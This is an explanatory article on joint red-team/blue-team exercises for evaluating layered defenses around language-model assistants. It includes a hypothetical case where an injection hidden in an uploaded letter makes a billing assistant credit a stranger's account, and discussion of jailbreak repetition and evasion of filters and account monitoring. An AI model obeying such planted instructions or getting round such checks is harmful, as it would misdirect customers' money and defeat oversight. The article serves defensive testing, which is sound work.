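# Joint attacker-defender exercises for evaluating layered defenses around language models

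## What a joint attacker-defender exercise is and how one is run on a language model

A joint attacker-defender exercise is a security test in which the people attacking a computer system and the people defending it work together, sharing plans, logs and results during the test. The attackers are the red team, and the defenders, who build, monitor and repair the defenses, are the blue team. Security staff call the exercise purple teaming because it combines the two. It usually produces a coverage table, which records whether each defense blocked, flagged or missed each attack technique.

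Companies developed joint attacker-defender exercises for their office networks, where an intruder has to get past several defenses in turn. Language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots, now often have similar layers of defense. A company that offers one to customers may add filters and monitoring, and the model's training leads it to refuse some requests. Attackers can test these defenses on their own and hand over a report at the end. The question is whether a joint exercise would help the company understand its defenses better than that report would.

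### One request through four layers

A hypothetical electricity supplier has a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant is a language model that can look up the signed-in customer's account, read documents the customer uploads, and credit up to $50 to an account. A customer writes that her last bill looks too high, and she attaches a letter about her old contract.

Her message first reaches an input filter, a separate program that judges text before the model gets it. Designs vary. One of the filters in *ACEA* (2026), an arena that sets attacking programs against defended chatbots, first blocks messages that match a list of suspicious patterns. It then has a language model score the rest for harmful intent from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above a threshold. Such a filter can log the text, the score, the rule that fired and the time. If the engineers connected it only to the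 chat box, the attached letter bypasses it. A filter that judges one message at a time also has trouble detecting harm spread across several messages. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), a study of attacks by several cooperating models, concludes that such a filter will typically pass every piece of a coordinated plan as harmless.

The model comes next, and it receives far more: the company's standing instructions, the whole conversation, the letter and the account record. Refusal training takes effect at this stage, but a refusal is just more text and doesn't trigger an alert. The log shows the conversation and a list of tool calls, which are the commands the model uses to operate other software such as the billing system. Someone has to read or classify the log afterwards to find out whether the model refused, partly complied or misunderstood.

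An output filter then checks the draft answer before the customer gets it. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) advised developers to check and filter all inputs and outputs, and released a model, Llama Guard, to do this. Output filters suit content that is recognizable from the text alone, such as abuse or instructions for a crime. But an account number looks the same whether it belongs to the customer in the chat or to her neighbor, so a filter without access to the customer records cannot distinguish a correct answer from a leak. An output filter also cannot prevent harm done through a tool call, because the tool has already moved the $50 by the time there is an answer to check.

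Account monitoring covers hours or weeks of activity. Programs and analysts search the logs of many conversations for patterns, such as one user setting off the input filter forty times in an afternoon or credits piling up on one account. Monitoring can connect messages that the filters judged separately, but it is slow, and an attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts makes the pattern harder to detect.

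### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections need separate treatment. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, for example someone who tries to talk the assistant out of its rules to get another person's account details. In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent. A sham claims adviser might write a customer's letter and hide in it an instruction to credit a different account. The customer uploads the letter in good faith, and the assistant reads the hidden instruction with the rest of the text. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.

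The confusion matters because the two attacks call for different behavior. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the model only needs to refuse a jailbreak. It has to ignore an injected instruction and still finish the user's task with the legitimate material around it.

Their measurements show that a layer can block planted instructions and still keep the model from completing the user's task. They attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with five types of injection on a standard set of simulated tasks. Without a defense, the model carried out the planted instruction in 33 percent of attacked tasks and completed the user's own task in 44 percent. Adding PromptGuard, a detector that removes the entire document when it flags an injection, lowered the first rate to 10 percent but also lowered the second to 26 percent. A blue team that tested the detector only on ordinary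 traffic would have missed this second drop, because the model completed 64 percent of clean tasks with the detector and 62 percent without it.

No single layer is likely to prevent prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes current countermeasures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. This is a good reason to have several layers and to know which of them are stopping attacks.

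### The teams and their catalogs

The colors come from American war games of the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. A red team in the strict sense works without warning the defenders, so the exercise tests their alertness as well as their equipment.

A joint exercise does not try to surprise the defenders. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2* (2021), a free guide from a company that sells attack-simulation software, calls it a "full knowledge" assessment, in which the red team explains and shows each attack as it happens and the defenders show how they detect it and respond. The guide adds a third group, threat intelligence analysts, who work out which attackers are likely to come and how they operate. It attributes much of the method's value to this analysis, because a red team can try thousands of routes to a goal, while a joint exercise concentrates on the likely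 ones.

Both teams need a common list of attacks, which enterprise exercises generally take from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior run by the American nonprofit MITRE. ATT&CK describes behavior at three levels of detail. A tactic is a goal, such as getting a first foothold in a network. A technique is a way to reach that goal, such as an email with a malicious link. A procedure is the exact series of steps that a particular attacker took. SCYTHE prefers procedures wherever possible, because a red team given only a technique's name falls back on a generic version.

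ATT&CK covers computers, networks, identities and cloud services, but not attacks such as corrupting a model's training data, which MITRE catalogs separately in ATLAS. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as modeled on ATT&CK and complementary to it, with entries drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by AI red teams. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which cross-reference an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it. CyberDefenders, in its glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, counted roughly 101 techniques in the May release, or about 170 with their subdivisions. MITRE also labels techniques by maturity as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which gives a team with only two days some idea of where to start.

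The electricity supplier needs both catalogs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends chaining them, with ATLAS for the steps against the model and ATT&CK for the steps against the systems around it. ATLAS covers the poisoned letter, while ATT&CK covers a stolen staff password that lets an outsider rewrite the assistant's standing instructions. The stolen password would defeat the assistant just as thoroughly as the letter.

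### The exercise, step by step

The exercise on the assistant follows SCYTHE's sequence with a few changes. The supplier's red team is two testers. Its blue team is the engineer who maintains the filters, the engineer who connected the model to the billing system, and a fraud analyst who handles the monitoring alerts. A coordinator keeps the record.

SCYTHE prefers to test live systems because they show most accurately what an attacker would meet. The supplier does not want real money to move, so it builds a copy with identical settings and fills it with fictitious customers. The fictitious data also help testers identify real leaks, since a language model can make up a plausible account number that a tester might mistake for a leak. For this reason, *ACEA* planted fabricated account numbers, override codes and a hidden secret in its test chatbots, so that any apparent leak could be checked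 against a known list.

The teams pick three techniques: a jailbreak in a single message, a jailbreak spread over several messages, and a prompt injection in an uploaded document. SCYTHE advises against spending much time on techniques that everyone already knows will get through. The useful techniques are those that should leave a log entry or raise an alert.

Before anything runs, each defender writes down which layer should react and what it should record. The filter engineer writes that the input filter will flag the letter. Without that note, any alert from any layer would look like a success, and no one would learn that the engineer was wrong about the filter.

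**Running the attack.** At 10:14 a tester, sharing her screen, uploads the letter from a fictitious customer's account. The defenders search their logs. The input filter has no entry because nobody had connected it to uploads. The model read the letter and sent a credit to a stranger's account, and the output filter passed a polite summary of the bill. At 10:52 account monitoring flags the credit because the receiving account has no link to the session.

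**Recording the result for each layer.** The letter's row is now complete, but the single-message jailbreak poses a difficulty. The input filter blocks it, the model never receives it, and the rest of the row stays empty. To fill it, the blue team sets the filter to log without blocking and the red team repeats the attack. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) builds an entire test bench on this idea: it holds 17 attack probes fixed, varies the defense, and reports what changes. The targets are simple stand-ins for AI systems, so the work demonstrates how to credit a block to a particular layer and leaves open how well any layer protects a real model. In the invented exercise the finished table looks like this:

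| Attack technique | Input filter | Model refusal | Output filter | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in a single message | Blocked | Blocked | Missed | Flagged |
| Jailbreak over several messages | Missed | Missed | Blocked | Missed |
| Prompt injection in an uploaded letter | Missed | Missed | Missed | Flagged after 38 minutes |

A language model can answer the same message differently on different days, so a single trial is weak evidence for recording a result such as "blocked" in a cell. *ACEA* ran thirty rounds for each pairing of a defense and a target. It also had to identify the models afterwards by matching request logs against the times of the tests. A coordinator can avoid this work by recording the model version and filter settings beside each result. Combining the cells into a single coverage score raises further problems.

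**Repairing and rerunning.** The filter engineer connects the input filter to uploads. The billing engineer changes the credit tool so that it refuses any account except the signed-in customer's, whatever the model requests. This is probably the sounder repair because it does not depend on anyone recognizing a suspicious sentence. The red team uploads the same letter again, then several others with the same purpose and different wording, in case the filter now stops only the original letter. SCYTHE cautions that a technique, unlike a software flaw, is never simply open or closed and that no patch eliminates it, so the row will need another test after the next change to the model.

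**Testing legitimate requests.** Finally, the blue team runs 200 genuine letters from the company archive, with names removed, through the repaired filter. It blocks 11. Letters from energy companies are full of commands, such as "pay by Friday" or "disregard our earlier notice", which the filter can mistake for attacks. The team raises the threshold and sends doubtful letters to a human clerk. It then reruns the attacks and the genuine letters together, because a setting that improves results on one set can worsen them on the other. The PromptGuard figures are a reason to also record whether the customer with the poisoned letter got an answer to her legitimate question about her bill.

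### What a separate report would contain

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) shows what attackers can deliver by themselves. In its case study, an automated platform made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model over 7,727 trials. The results list each finding with a severity grade, the prompt and response that prove it, and tags that link it to public catalogs, including separate ATLAS entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking. They also show that one search method averaged 25.4 trials per goal while two others averaged about nine, which helps in judging how determined an attacker would have to be.

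The headline attack success rate of 85 percent matches the number of findings divided by the number of attacks (573 out of 674), but the breakdown of outcomes lists 401 jailbreaks, or 59.5 percent of attacks.

In a report of this kind on the electricity supplier, the attackers would state that an uploaded letter produced an unauthorized credit, rate the problem as severe, attach the letter and recommend better document screening. All of this would be correct, but from outside they could not know about the flag at 10:52 or that the input filter had never received the letter. The company might then spend a month improving a filter that was not connected.

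But the per-layer record comes from access to the logs, which doesn't require putting both teams in one room. After a covert test at a European bank, the defenders write their own report. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), it covers the attack from their side, using logs, detections and other sources. The red and blue reports together would yield much of a coverage table, but without the immediate repair and rerun. The Dutch central bank's *ART Purple Team Guide* (2026) uses the two methods in sequence. Joint sessions start from the red team's report, and the attackers replay their attack step by step while the defenders tune their detection rules and document what they missed.

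The covert test also measures whether defenders notice an unannounced attack, which a joint exercise cannot do. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) states that joint work does not replace the secret phase. At the electricity supplier, the fraud analyst knew at 10:14 that an attack was coming, so the exercise cannot show whether she would have acted on the 10:52 flag without warning.

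In AI, the line between joint and separate testing is blurry. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a working definition of AI red teaming in which testing typically takes place in controlled conditions and with the developer's collaboration, and it notes that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. A "red-team report" on a language model may therefore come from outsiders who could only chat with the model, or from people who spent weeks talking to the engineers.

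### How the term reached machine learning

Before chatbots were a mass product, *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) adapted a color wheel of team roles from information security to machine learning. The yellow team builds the model, red attacks it and blue works out defenses. Orange teaches the builders about attacks, green builds the defenses into the next version, and purple turns successful attacks into protective measures and a standard set of tests. If a repair would reduce performance too much, the unrepaired attack goes to a review board as a known risk. The paper also proposes that each team have a catalog like ATT&CK, with red recording the attacks that worked and green recording the matching remedies. This comes close to a coverage table. The paper does not test whether teams organized this way build safer models.

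Meta brought the word to a much larger audience on December 7, 2023, with Purple Llama, a collection of free tools for developers. One part, CyberSec Eval, tests how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. The other, Llama Guard, is a filter. Meta said the name reflected the need to both attack and defend, and described purple teaming as a collaborative approach. But a developer could use both tools without involving an attacker. The package was also weak on prompt injection, one of the two attacks described above. Willison (2023) found that the accompanying guide mentioned it only once and wrongly defined it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is a jailbreak.

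The term has since acquired a second meaning. He and colleagues use "purple-teaming" for an automated form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. One program learns to write prompt injections that succeed against the model, and the researchers then train the model to ignore them while completing the user's task. A training procedure takes the place of the blue team. Nobody consults a log or compares one layer with another, and the result is an altered model rather than the table and list of repairs that a joint exercise would produce. The procedure goes from attack to training only once, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass cannot reveal weaknesses that emerge only in the retrained model. A rerun with live attackers is one way to look for them.

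Both activities deserve study, but results from one do not carry over to the other just because they share a name. If the attack success rate falls after adversarial training, that is evidence about the training method and the attacks used in it, not about whether the electricity supplier's engineers would have found the unconnected filter sooner with a red tester beside them. Similarly, faster detection at a bank after a week of joint sessions does not show whether a model trained on this month's injections will withstand next month's.

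## What a coverage table measures, in theory and in enterprise security

The electricity supplier's exercise ended with a table that had attack techniques on one axis and layers on the other. Managers and auditors usually want a single number from such a table, and the two obvious candidates are coverage and the attack success rate. Coverage is the share of listed techniques that the defense stops at or above a set rate. The attack success rate here is the share of attempts that end in the harmful result.

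- Coverage at threshold *t* = techniques with at least *t* of their attempts stopped ÷ all techniques on the list
- Attack success rate = attempts that get through ÷ all attempts

Some AI researchers also train automated attackers by rewarding them for covering many strategies. Coverage has a longer record as a measurement in enterprise security, where researchers have checked how well it works.

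### One test, two scores

Suppose the supplier runs a larger test before it repairs anything. The red team makes 100 attempts with each of four techniques. Each attempt meets the input filter, the model and the output filter in that order. Account monitoring isn't in the table because it acts after the customer has received the answer. The numbers are invented.

| Attack technique | Stopped by input filter | Stopped by model refusal | Stopped by output filter | Got through |
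|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Jailbreak in a single message | 90 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Jailbreak in a second language | 40 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| C. Jailbreak over several messages | 5 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| D. Prompt injection in an uploaded letter | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

In all, 77 of 400 attempts succeed, an attack success rate of about 19 percent. The defense covers three of the four techniques at a threshold of 90 percent, so coverage is 75 percent.

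Neither figure shows how much the supplier depends on its output filter. The multi-message jailbreak counts as covered, but the output filter alone stopped 80 of the 90 attempts that were blocked. If a bad update disabled that filter, coverage would fall from 75 to 25 percent, and 90 of 100 multi-message jailbreaks would get through, compared with 2 of 100 single-message ones.

Averages also hide the attacker's best choice. The 19 percent is the success rate of an attacker who spreads attempts evenly over four techniques and never learns which one works best. A real attacker who tried each technique a few times would soon settle on the uploaded letter and succeed 60 percent of the time.

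Either score can also change while the defense stays the same. If the red team had made 700 single-message attempts instead of 100, the attack success rate would have been 83 in 1,000, or 8 percent. If it had listed three variants of the single-message jailbreak as separate techniques, coverage would have been five out of six. Raising the threshold to 95 percent would leave only one technique covered. Stopping 90 of 100 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 83 to 94 percent, so repeating the same test could easily put the multi-message jailbreak below the original threshold.

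Attackers working alone could calculate the 19 percent and the 75 percent, because they know which of their attempts succeeded. They would need the defenders' logs to learn that one filter stopped 80 of the attempts, which is the best argument for keeping the whole table instead of a single score.

### Testing every layer on every attack

The output filter stopped one single-message jailbreak. Its success rate on that technique could be 1 in 100 if all attempts count, or 1 in 2 if only the attempts that reached it count. The supplier can't use either figure to predict what would happen if the input filter failed, because 98 of the 100 attempts never reached the output filter.

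The testers can fix this by running every layer in log-only mode, as the blue team did with the input filter in the first exercise. This is harder with an output filter, because when the model refuses, the filter has only harmless text to judge. To test that filter, they need a copy of the model without refusal training or a set of harmful answers prepared in advance. They can then record what each layer would have done with the same 100 attempts.

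MITRE makes a similar separation when it tests commercial security products. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a detection test in which the whole attack runs without intervention, so that every step can trigger an alert, and a separate protection test in which products are allowed to block. If products could block during the detection test, one that stopped the first step would leave no evidence of whether it could detect later steps.

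For jailbreak defenses, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused tests. One attacks each safeguard separately and compares which harmful requests succeed. The other collects the final prompts from all those attacks and scores every safeguard on every prompt. Only the second corresponds to a deployed system, where a single prompt has to get past all the layers. For example, a request for another customer's address might get past each of two filters when worded differently for each, but no single wording might get past both. The study also scores the undefended model on the same prompts as a control, because a convoluted prompt may get past the filters and still fail to produce anything harmful.

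Log-only results do not replace a test with all the layers switched on, because layers can interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) stacked four defenses around the memory store of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. When the researchers wrapped the defenses around one another, the one that reorders search results could no longer reach the store and failed on every question. They fixed the bug before the reported runs. It was easy to notice because it caused a crash, but they point out that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. The supplier therefore needs one run in log-only mode to see what each layer can do, and another with blocking on to see whether the layers work together.

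### Layers that miss the same attacks

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the layers' miss rates to get the probability that an attack succeeds, assuming the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together let through one in a thousand.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the layers miss attempts independently, which is a demanding condition. In the second-language jailbreak, 6 of 100 attempts got through. Suppose a log-only run shows that, on their own, the input filter misses 60 of the 100 attempts, the model misses 40, and the output filter misses 16. Multiplying these rates predicts just under 4 successes. The actual number is higher because the model refused 75 percent of the attempts that the input filter would have blocked but only 50 percent of those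 that the filter missed. Some attempts were easier for both layers to recognize.

The error can be much larger. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured overlap with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when two layers' failures are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. The highest value, 0.646, was between two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. If two layers each missed 10 percent of attacks and their failures were this correlated on individual prompts, both would miss 6.8 percent of attacks, compared with 1 percent if their failures were unrelated.

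Most of the overlap between the two probes' failures probably came from the requests, some of which were harder for any safeguard to catch. The probes read the same network and learned from the same training data, but the correlation was only 0.026 above the study's baseline. Overlap caused by difficult requests is harder to fix, since replacing one probe with a different kind of detector may not help much. The product the supplier calculated is wrong whatever caused the overlap.

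Software engineers met this problem decades ago in multi-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson measured the failures and found that they were not independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which examines whether rule-based and model-based checks on an agent's actions fail independently, cites their work. The paper adds that other researchers had already measured correlated errors across language models from different vendors, so buying each layer from a different company doesn't guarantee that the layers will fail independently.

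Independence is especially doubtful when the layers are themselves language models. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that model-based checkers often fail for the same reasons as the models they check, and that layers with common causes of failure give little more protection than one layer. It lists as an open question whether the protections around an agent fail independently enough for layering to provide real assurance. A coordinator can avoid assuming independence by counting the attempts that all layers missed in the log-only run, then confirming the count with blocking on.

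### What twenty tries do

A coverage table records single attempts, but an attacker can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The second-language jailbreak counts as covered because it succeeds only 6 percent of the time, but an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has about a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

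Six percent is realistic for a current model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes test results for new models, estimates the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with weapons succeeds in a single attempt. In November 2026 it listed 6.2 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on biological weapons and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. Under the simple formula, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 72 percent for Gemini and 25 percent for GPT. For GPT, it would reach 76 percent in 100 attempts.

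Those results are upper estimates for an attacker who wants one particular thing, because the tries are not independent. A model may comply easily with some requests and almost never with others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents this with a Beta distribution, which describes how the chance of success varies across requests. If the average chance is 6 percent and most requests are close to zero (parameters 0.3 and 4.7), at least one of twenty tries at a randomly chosen request succeeds about 40 percent of the time. An attacker who picks a new request at random for each try, and will accept any success, gets at least one 71 percent of the time. The same table can therefore imply quite different risks from a customer who wants one neighbor's address and from a thief who will take anyone's.

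The measured attack success rate depends as much on the judge as on the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent a model the same harmful requests repeatedly, with identical wording. The attack success rate reached 100 percent when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50 percent when another language model, Qwen3, graded the answers, and 42 percent in an informal manual review. The study leaves open how much of the gain from repetition comes from harmful answers and how much from incoherent ones that the grader wrongly counts as successes. It recommends publishing the record of individual attempts and the failure rate at several numbers of tries. A coverage table could include the rate at more than one number of tries by adding a second figure to each cell for the result after 20 tries.

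Account monitoring also becomes more valuable when attackers can try repeatedly. If monitoring suspends an account after five failed jailbreaks, an attacker with a 6 percent chance per try has a 27 percent chance of succeeding instead of 71 percent. A table of single attempts doesn't show this benefit. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can easily open new accounts, so the red team should also test account creation.

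Adaptive attackers do more than repeat the same attempt, and research attacks have beaten whole pipelines by defeating one layer at a time. This is one reason to measure how much effort an attack takes as well as how often attacks succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Adding hundreds of hopeless attempts to the test would lower the attack success rate but would not make the cheapest working attack more expensive. Such scores may not match what happens in live traffic.

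### Weighting by severity

The table counts every success equally, whether it reveals a tariff already on the website or empties an account. Severity weights correct for this, but people can disagree sharply about them. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) described such a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off public access. Anthropic called the problem a potential narrow jailbreak, and its exact severity remained contested.

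When it restored access, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading such findings, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or attack types it works on.
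- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone with the recipe needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the recipe.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Graders may raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another open finding, but they may not lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the grading at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same output now rates zero because every scanner finds the flaw.

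A severity weight can therefore go out of date without any change to the model or its defenses. The score also depends heavily on the choice of weights, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, and the four techniques in the supplier's table are assigned to levels 1 through 4 with the prompt injection as the most severe, the weights are 1, 3, 9 and 27. The defense then covers 13 out of 40, or 32.5 percent of the total weight. If the order is reversed so that the injection is the least severe, weighted coverage is 97.5 percent. Unweighted coverage was 75 percent. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should also publish the weights, especially a company that is grading jailbreaks of its own product.

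*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10, 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. The rating, which may become an industry standard, is modeled on CVSS, the 0-to-10 score that security teams use for software flaws.

Scale AI, which sells red-team testing, recommends scoring the request and the answer separately in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Graders score the request first, from the prompt alone, because seeing how harmful the answer is would sway their judgment of the prompt. They then score the answer by how much the user would still have to do to carry out an attack. A user who gets an explanation still has to write code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has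 to find a target. The two scores together determine the finding's priority. A working scanner is a medium-priority finding if the user asked to check his own code and a critical one if he named a victim.

Graders apply these scores to the whole conversation, so they treat three partial answers that add up to a tool as if the model had provided the tool in one answer. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. In September 2026, Scale AI sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models and used a narrower test, which was whether an answer was offensive and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave such an answer to 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16 percent, and the two best did so for under 1 percent.

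For the supplier, separate scores would distinguish the successful injections that moved money, out of the 60, from those that only produced an odd sentence in the reply. They would also show whether a fix blocks legitimate requests. If the filter engineer stops the injections by blocking every letter that contains an instruction, coverage rises to 100 percent, and the false positives appear only in the scores for legitimate requests.

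### What ATT&CK coverage means in security products

Enterprise security has long used coverage as a metric. Companies commonly ask how many ATT&CK techniques their endpoint products cover. These products watch laptops and servers for signs of attack, mostly using rules that describe suspicious behavior. Rule writers usually label each rule with an ATT&CK technique, and vendors add up the labels.

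In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined these labels in three commercial products. In October 2022 they collected 867 rules from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic, and checked them against the 191 techniques then in the catalog. The products covered 55, 52 and 48 percent of the techniques, respectively, with a technique counted as covered if it had at least one rule. About one in ten covered techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique.

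Many of the labels belonged to rules that analysts would rarely act on. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the likely damage with the chance that an alert is real. When the researchers kept only high-risk rules, coverage fell by half, to 25 percent for Splunk and 26 percent for Elastic.

Full coverage would not have been a sensible goal either. No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques, and three researchers read the catalog's descriptions to work out why. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection was ineffective, often because it would cause too many false alarms. Another 13 targeted infrastructure that an endpoint product doesn't watch, and 8 took place on someone else's systems, such as an attacker reading the company's social media pages. Adding rules for some of these would raise a vendor's score but give its customers more false alarms.

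The labels were also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a particular piece of malware or a named criminal group, for which at least two products had dedicated rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one of the 37. Splunk and Elastic had nearly identical rules for the same misuse of a Windows network tool, but one labeled it as stealing data and the other as controlling an infected machine. Both labels were defensible, but an analyst might reach a different conclusion about the intruder's purpose depending on which product the company had bought.

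The study shows that "covered" can mean only that someone wrote a rule and gave it a label. Because it compared those labels and ran no attacks, it doesn't show how many intrusions any product would miss. MITRE's guidelines warn against treating the catalog as a bingo card, but a cyber risk assessment company told the researchers that its customers did so and took 90 percent coverage to mean 90 percent secure. The supplier could make the same mistake with ATLAS by marking prompt injection as covered because one filter stopped one letter.

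### What happened when MITRE ran the attacks

MITRE's product evaluations are a stronger test because MITRE carries out the attacks. It imitates a known attacker group step by step against each vendor's product and records whether the product detected nothing, logged the event, or raised an alert with some explanation. Shen and colleagues reanalyzed about 16,400 detection results for 37 vendors from the four rounds between 2018 and 2022.

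They found that several vendors claimed perfect or near-perfect performance, which MITRE's published results contradict. CrowdStrike, for example, claimed 100 percent detection coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round, which consisted of 174 smaller steps. Its product missed 22 of the smaller steps entirely and raised no alarm for another 88, so it raised alarms for 64, or 37 percent. Scoring by the larger steps inflates the result because detecting any part of a step can count as detecting the whole step.

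Results for a technique also failed to carry over from one attack to another. In the 2020 round, every product MITRE tested detected an attacker compressing stolen files before removing them. In the 2022 round, which used a different procedure for the same technique, 1 of 30 products detected it. Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. This supports SCYTHE's preference for exact procedures in joint exercises. It is also a reason for the supplier to test many different letters before it writes "blocked" beside prompt injection.

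Testing techniques one at a time can also understate a defense that works by connecting events. In the nine protection tests of 2022, between 53 and 95 percent of the participating products blocked the attack. One of the lowest rates was in a two-step test in which the attacker copied system data, which 12 of 22 products stopped. Copying a disk isn't suspicious enough on its own, and the products had no earlier steps to connect it to. Stealthier methods in that test and some of the other low-scoring ones may explain part of the difference. Still, account monitoring at the supplier would also have no earlier events to connect if the red team tested each message from a fresh account.

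Like defenders in a joint exercise, vendors in MITRE's 2024 round could change their configuration and try again. They had a day to do so after the detection tests, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. MITRE marks detections that depend on such a change. Forrester warns that vendors who advertise 100 percent may have used settings no customer could tolerate, or may have shown only part of their results. In a joint exercise, a score from after a repair is useful evidence that the repair works on that attack, but a supplier that reports only that score would also be showing only part of its results.

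Shen and colleagues could not calculate false alarms because the early rounds published no figures on them. In 2024, MITRE added harmless background activity and a count of alerts. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations* that some vendors then had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reported that in the 2025 round, three of the 11 vendors blocked actions in a test where every action was legitimate. Some products produced a handful of alerts per scenario and others produced hundreds. MITRE abandoned one test because it could not reliably separate an administrator's normal work from an attack. Writing a filter for letters full of commands involves the same problem.

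Participation fell from 19 vendors in 2024 to those 11. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn, saying they wanted to focus on product development. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's Charles Clancy conceded that the test may have become too hard. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which stayed in, said the test had turned into "vendor theater". Clancy also cautioned against comparing results from different years, because the attacks change each time. Any company that updates its list of techniques between exercises, as it should, has the same problem. It can keep a fixed set of old attacks for comparison, but the defenders will have tuned their layers to those attacks.

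### Evidence on purple teaming itself

Purple-team data show that defenses often log an attack without alerting anyone, a weakness that a table of blocked and missed attacks would hide. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends measuring first what fraction of the attack behavior appears in the logs, then what fraction of the logged behavior the system detects. If a study reports only the second figure, readers can't tell a weak detector from a missing log. The guide also separates detection from alerting, because some detections may never reach an analyst.

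The available figures come from vendors. Security Risk Advisors (2026), a consulting firm that sells purple-team exercises, summarized more than 160 of them, covering over 8,300 tests of attacker behavior:

| Attacker behavior | Logged | Alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a stolen authentication ticket | 42% | 16% |
| Downloading files in bulk from SharePoint | 70% | 24% |
| Setting up a scheduled task to keep access | 66% | 27% |
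| Controlling a machine through encrypted web traffic | 47% | 10% |

Picus Security, which sells attack-simulation software, found a similar gap. Its customers' systems logged 58 percent of simulated attacks but raised alerts for 14 percent, SecurityBrief US reported. Neither company's customers are a random sample of businesses, and both companies profit from evidence that defenses need more testing. But the gap is large in both datasets, even though one comes from human-led exercises and the other from automated simulations. The supplier has a similar problem with refusals, which appear in the conversation log but don't alert anyone.

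Prevention rates in the Picus data also vary widely around the averages. Defenses blocked only 1 percent of attempts to stop a computer from recording its command history. For the ten ransomware families that defenses stopped least often, average prevention fell from about 44 percent in 2025 to 32 percent in 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. Selection may explain some of that decline, because the ten worst results of any year are likely to include some that were better the year before.

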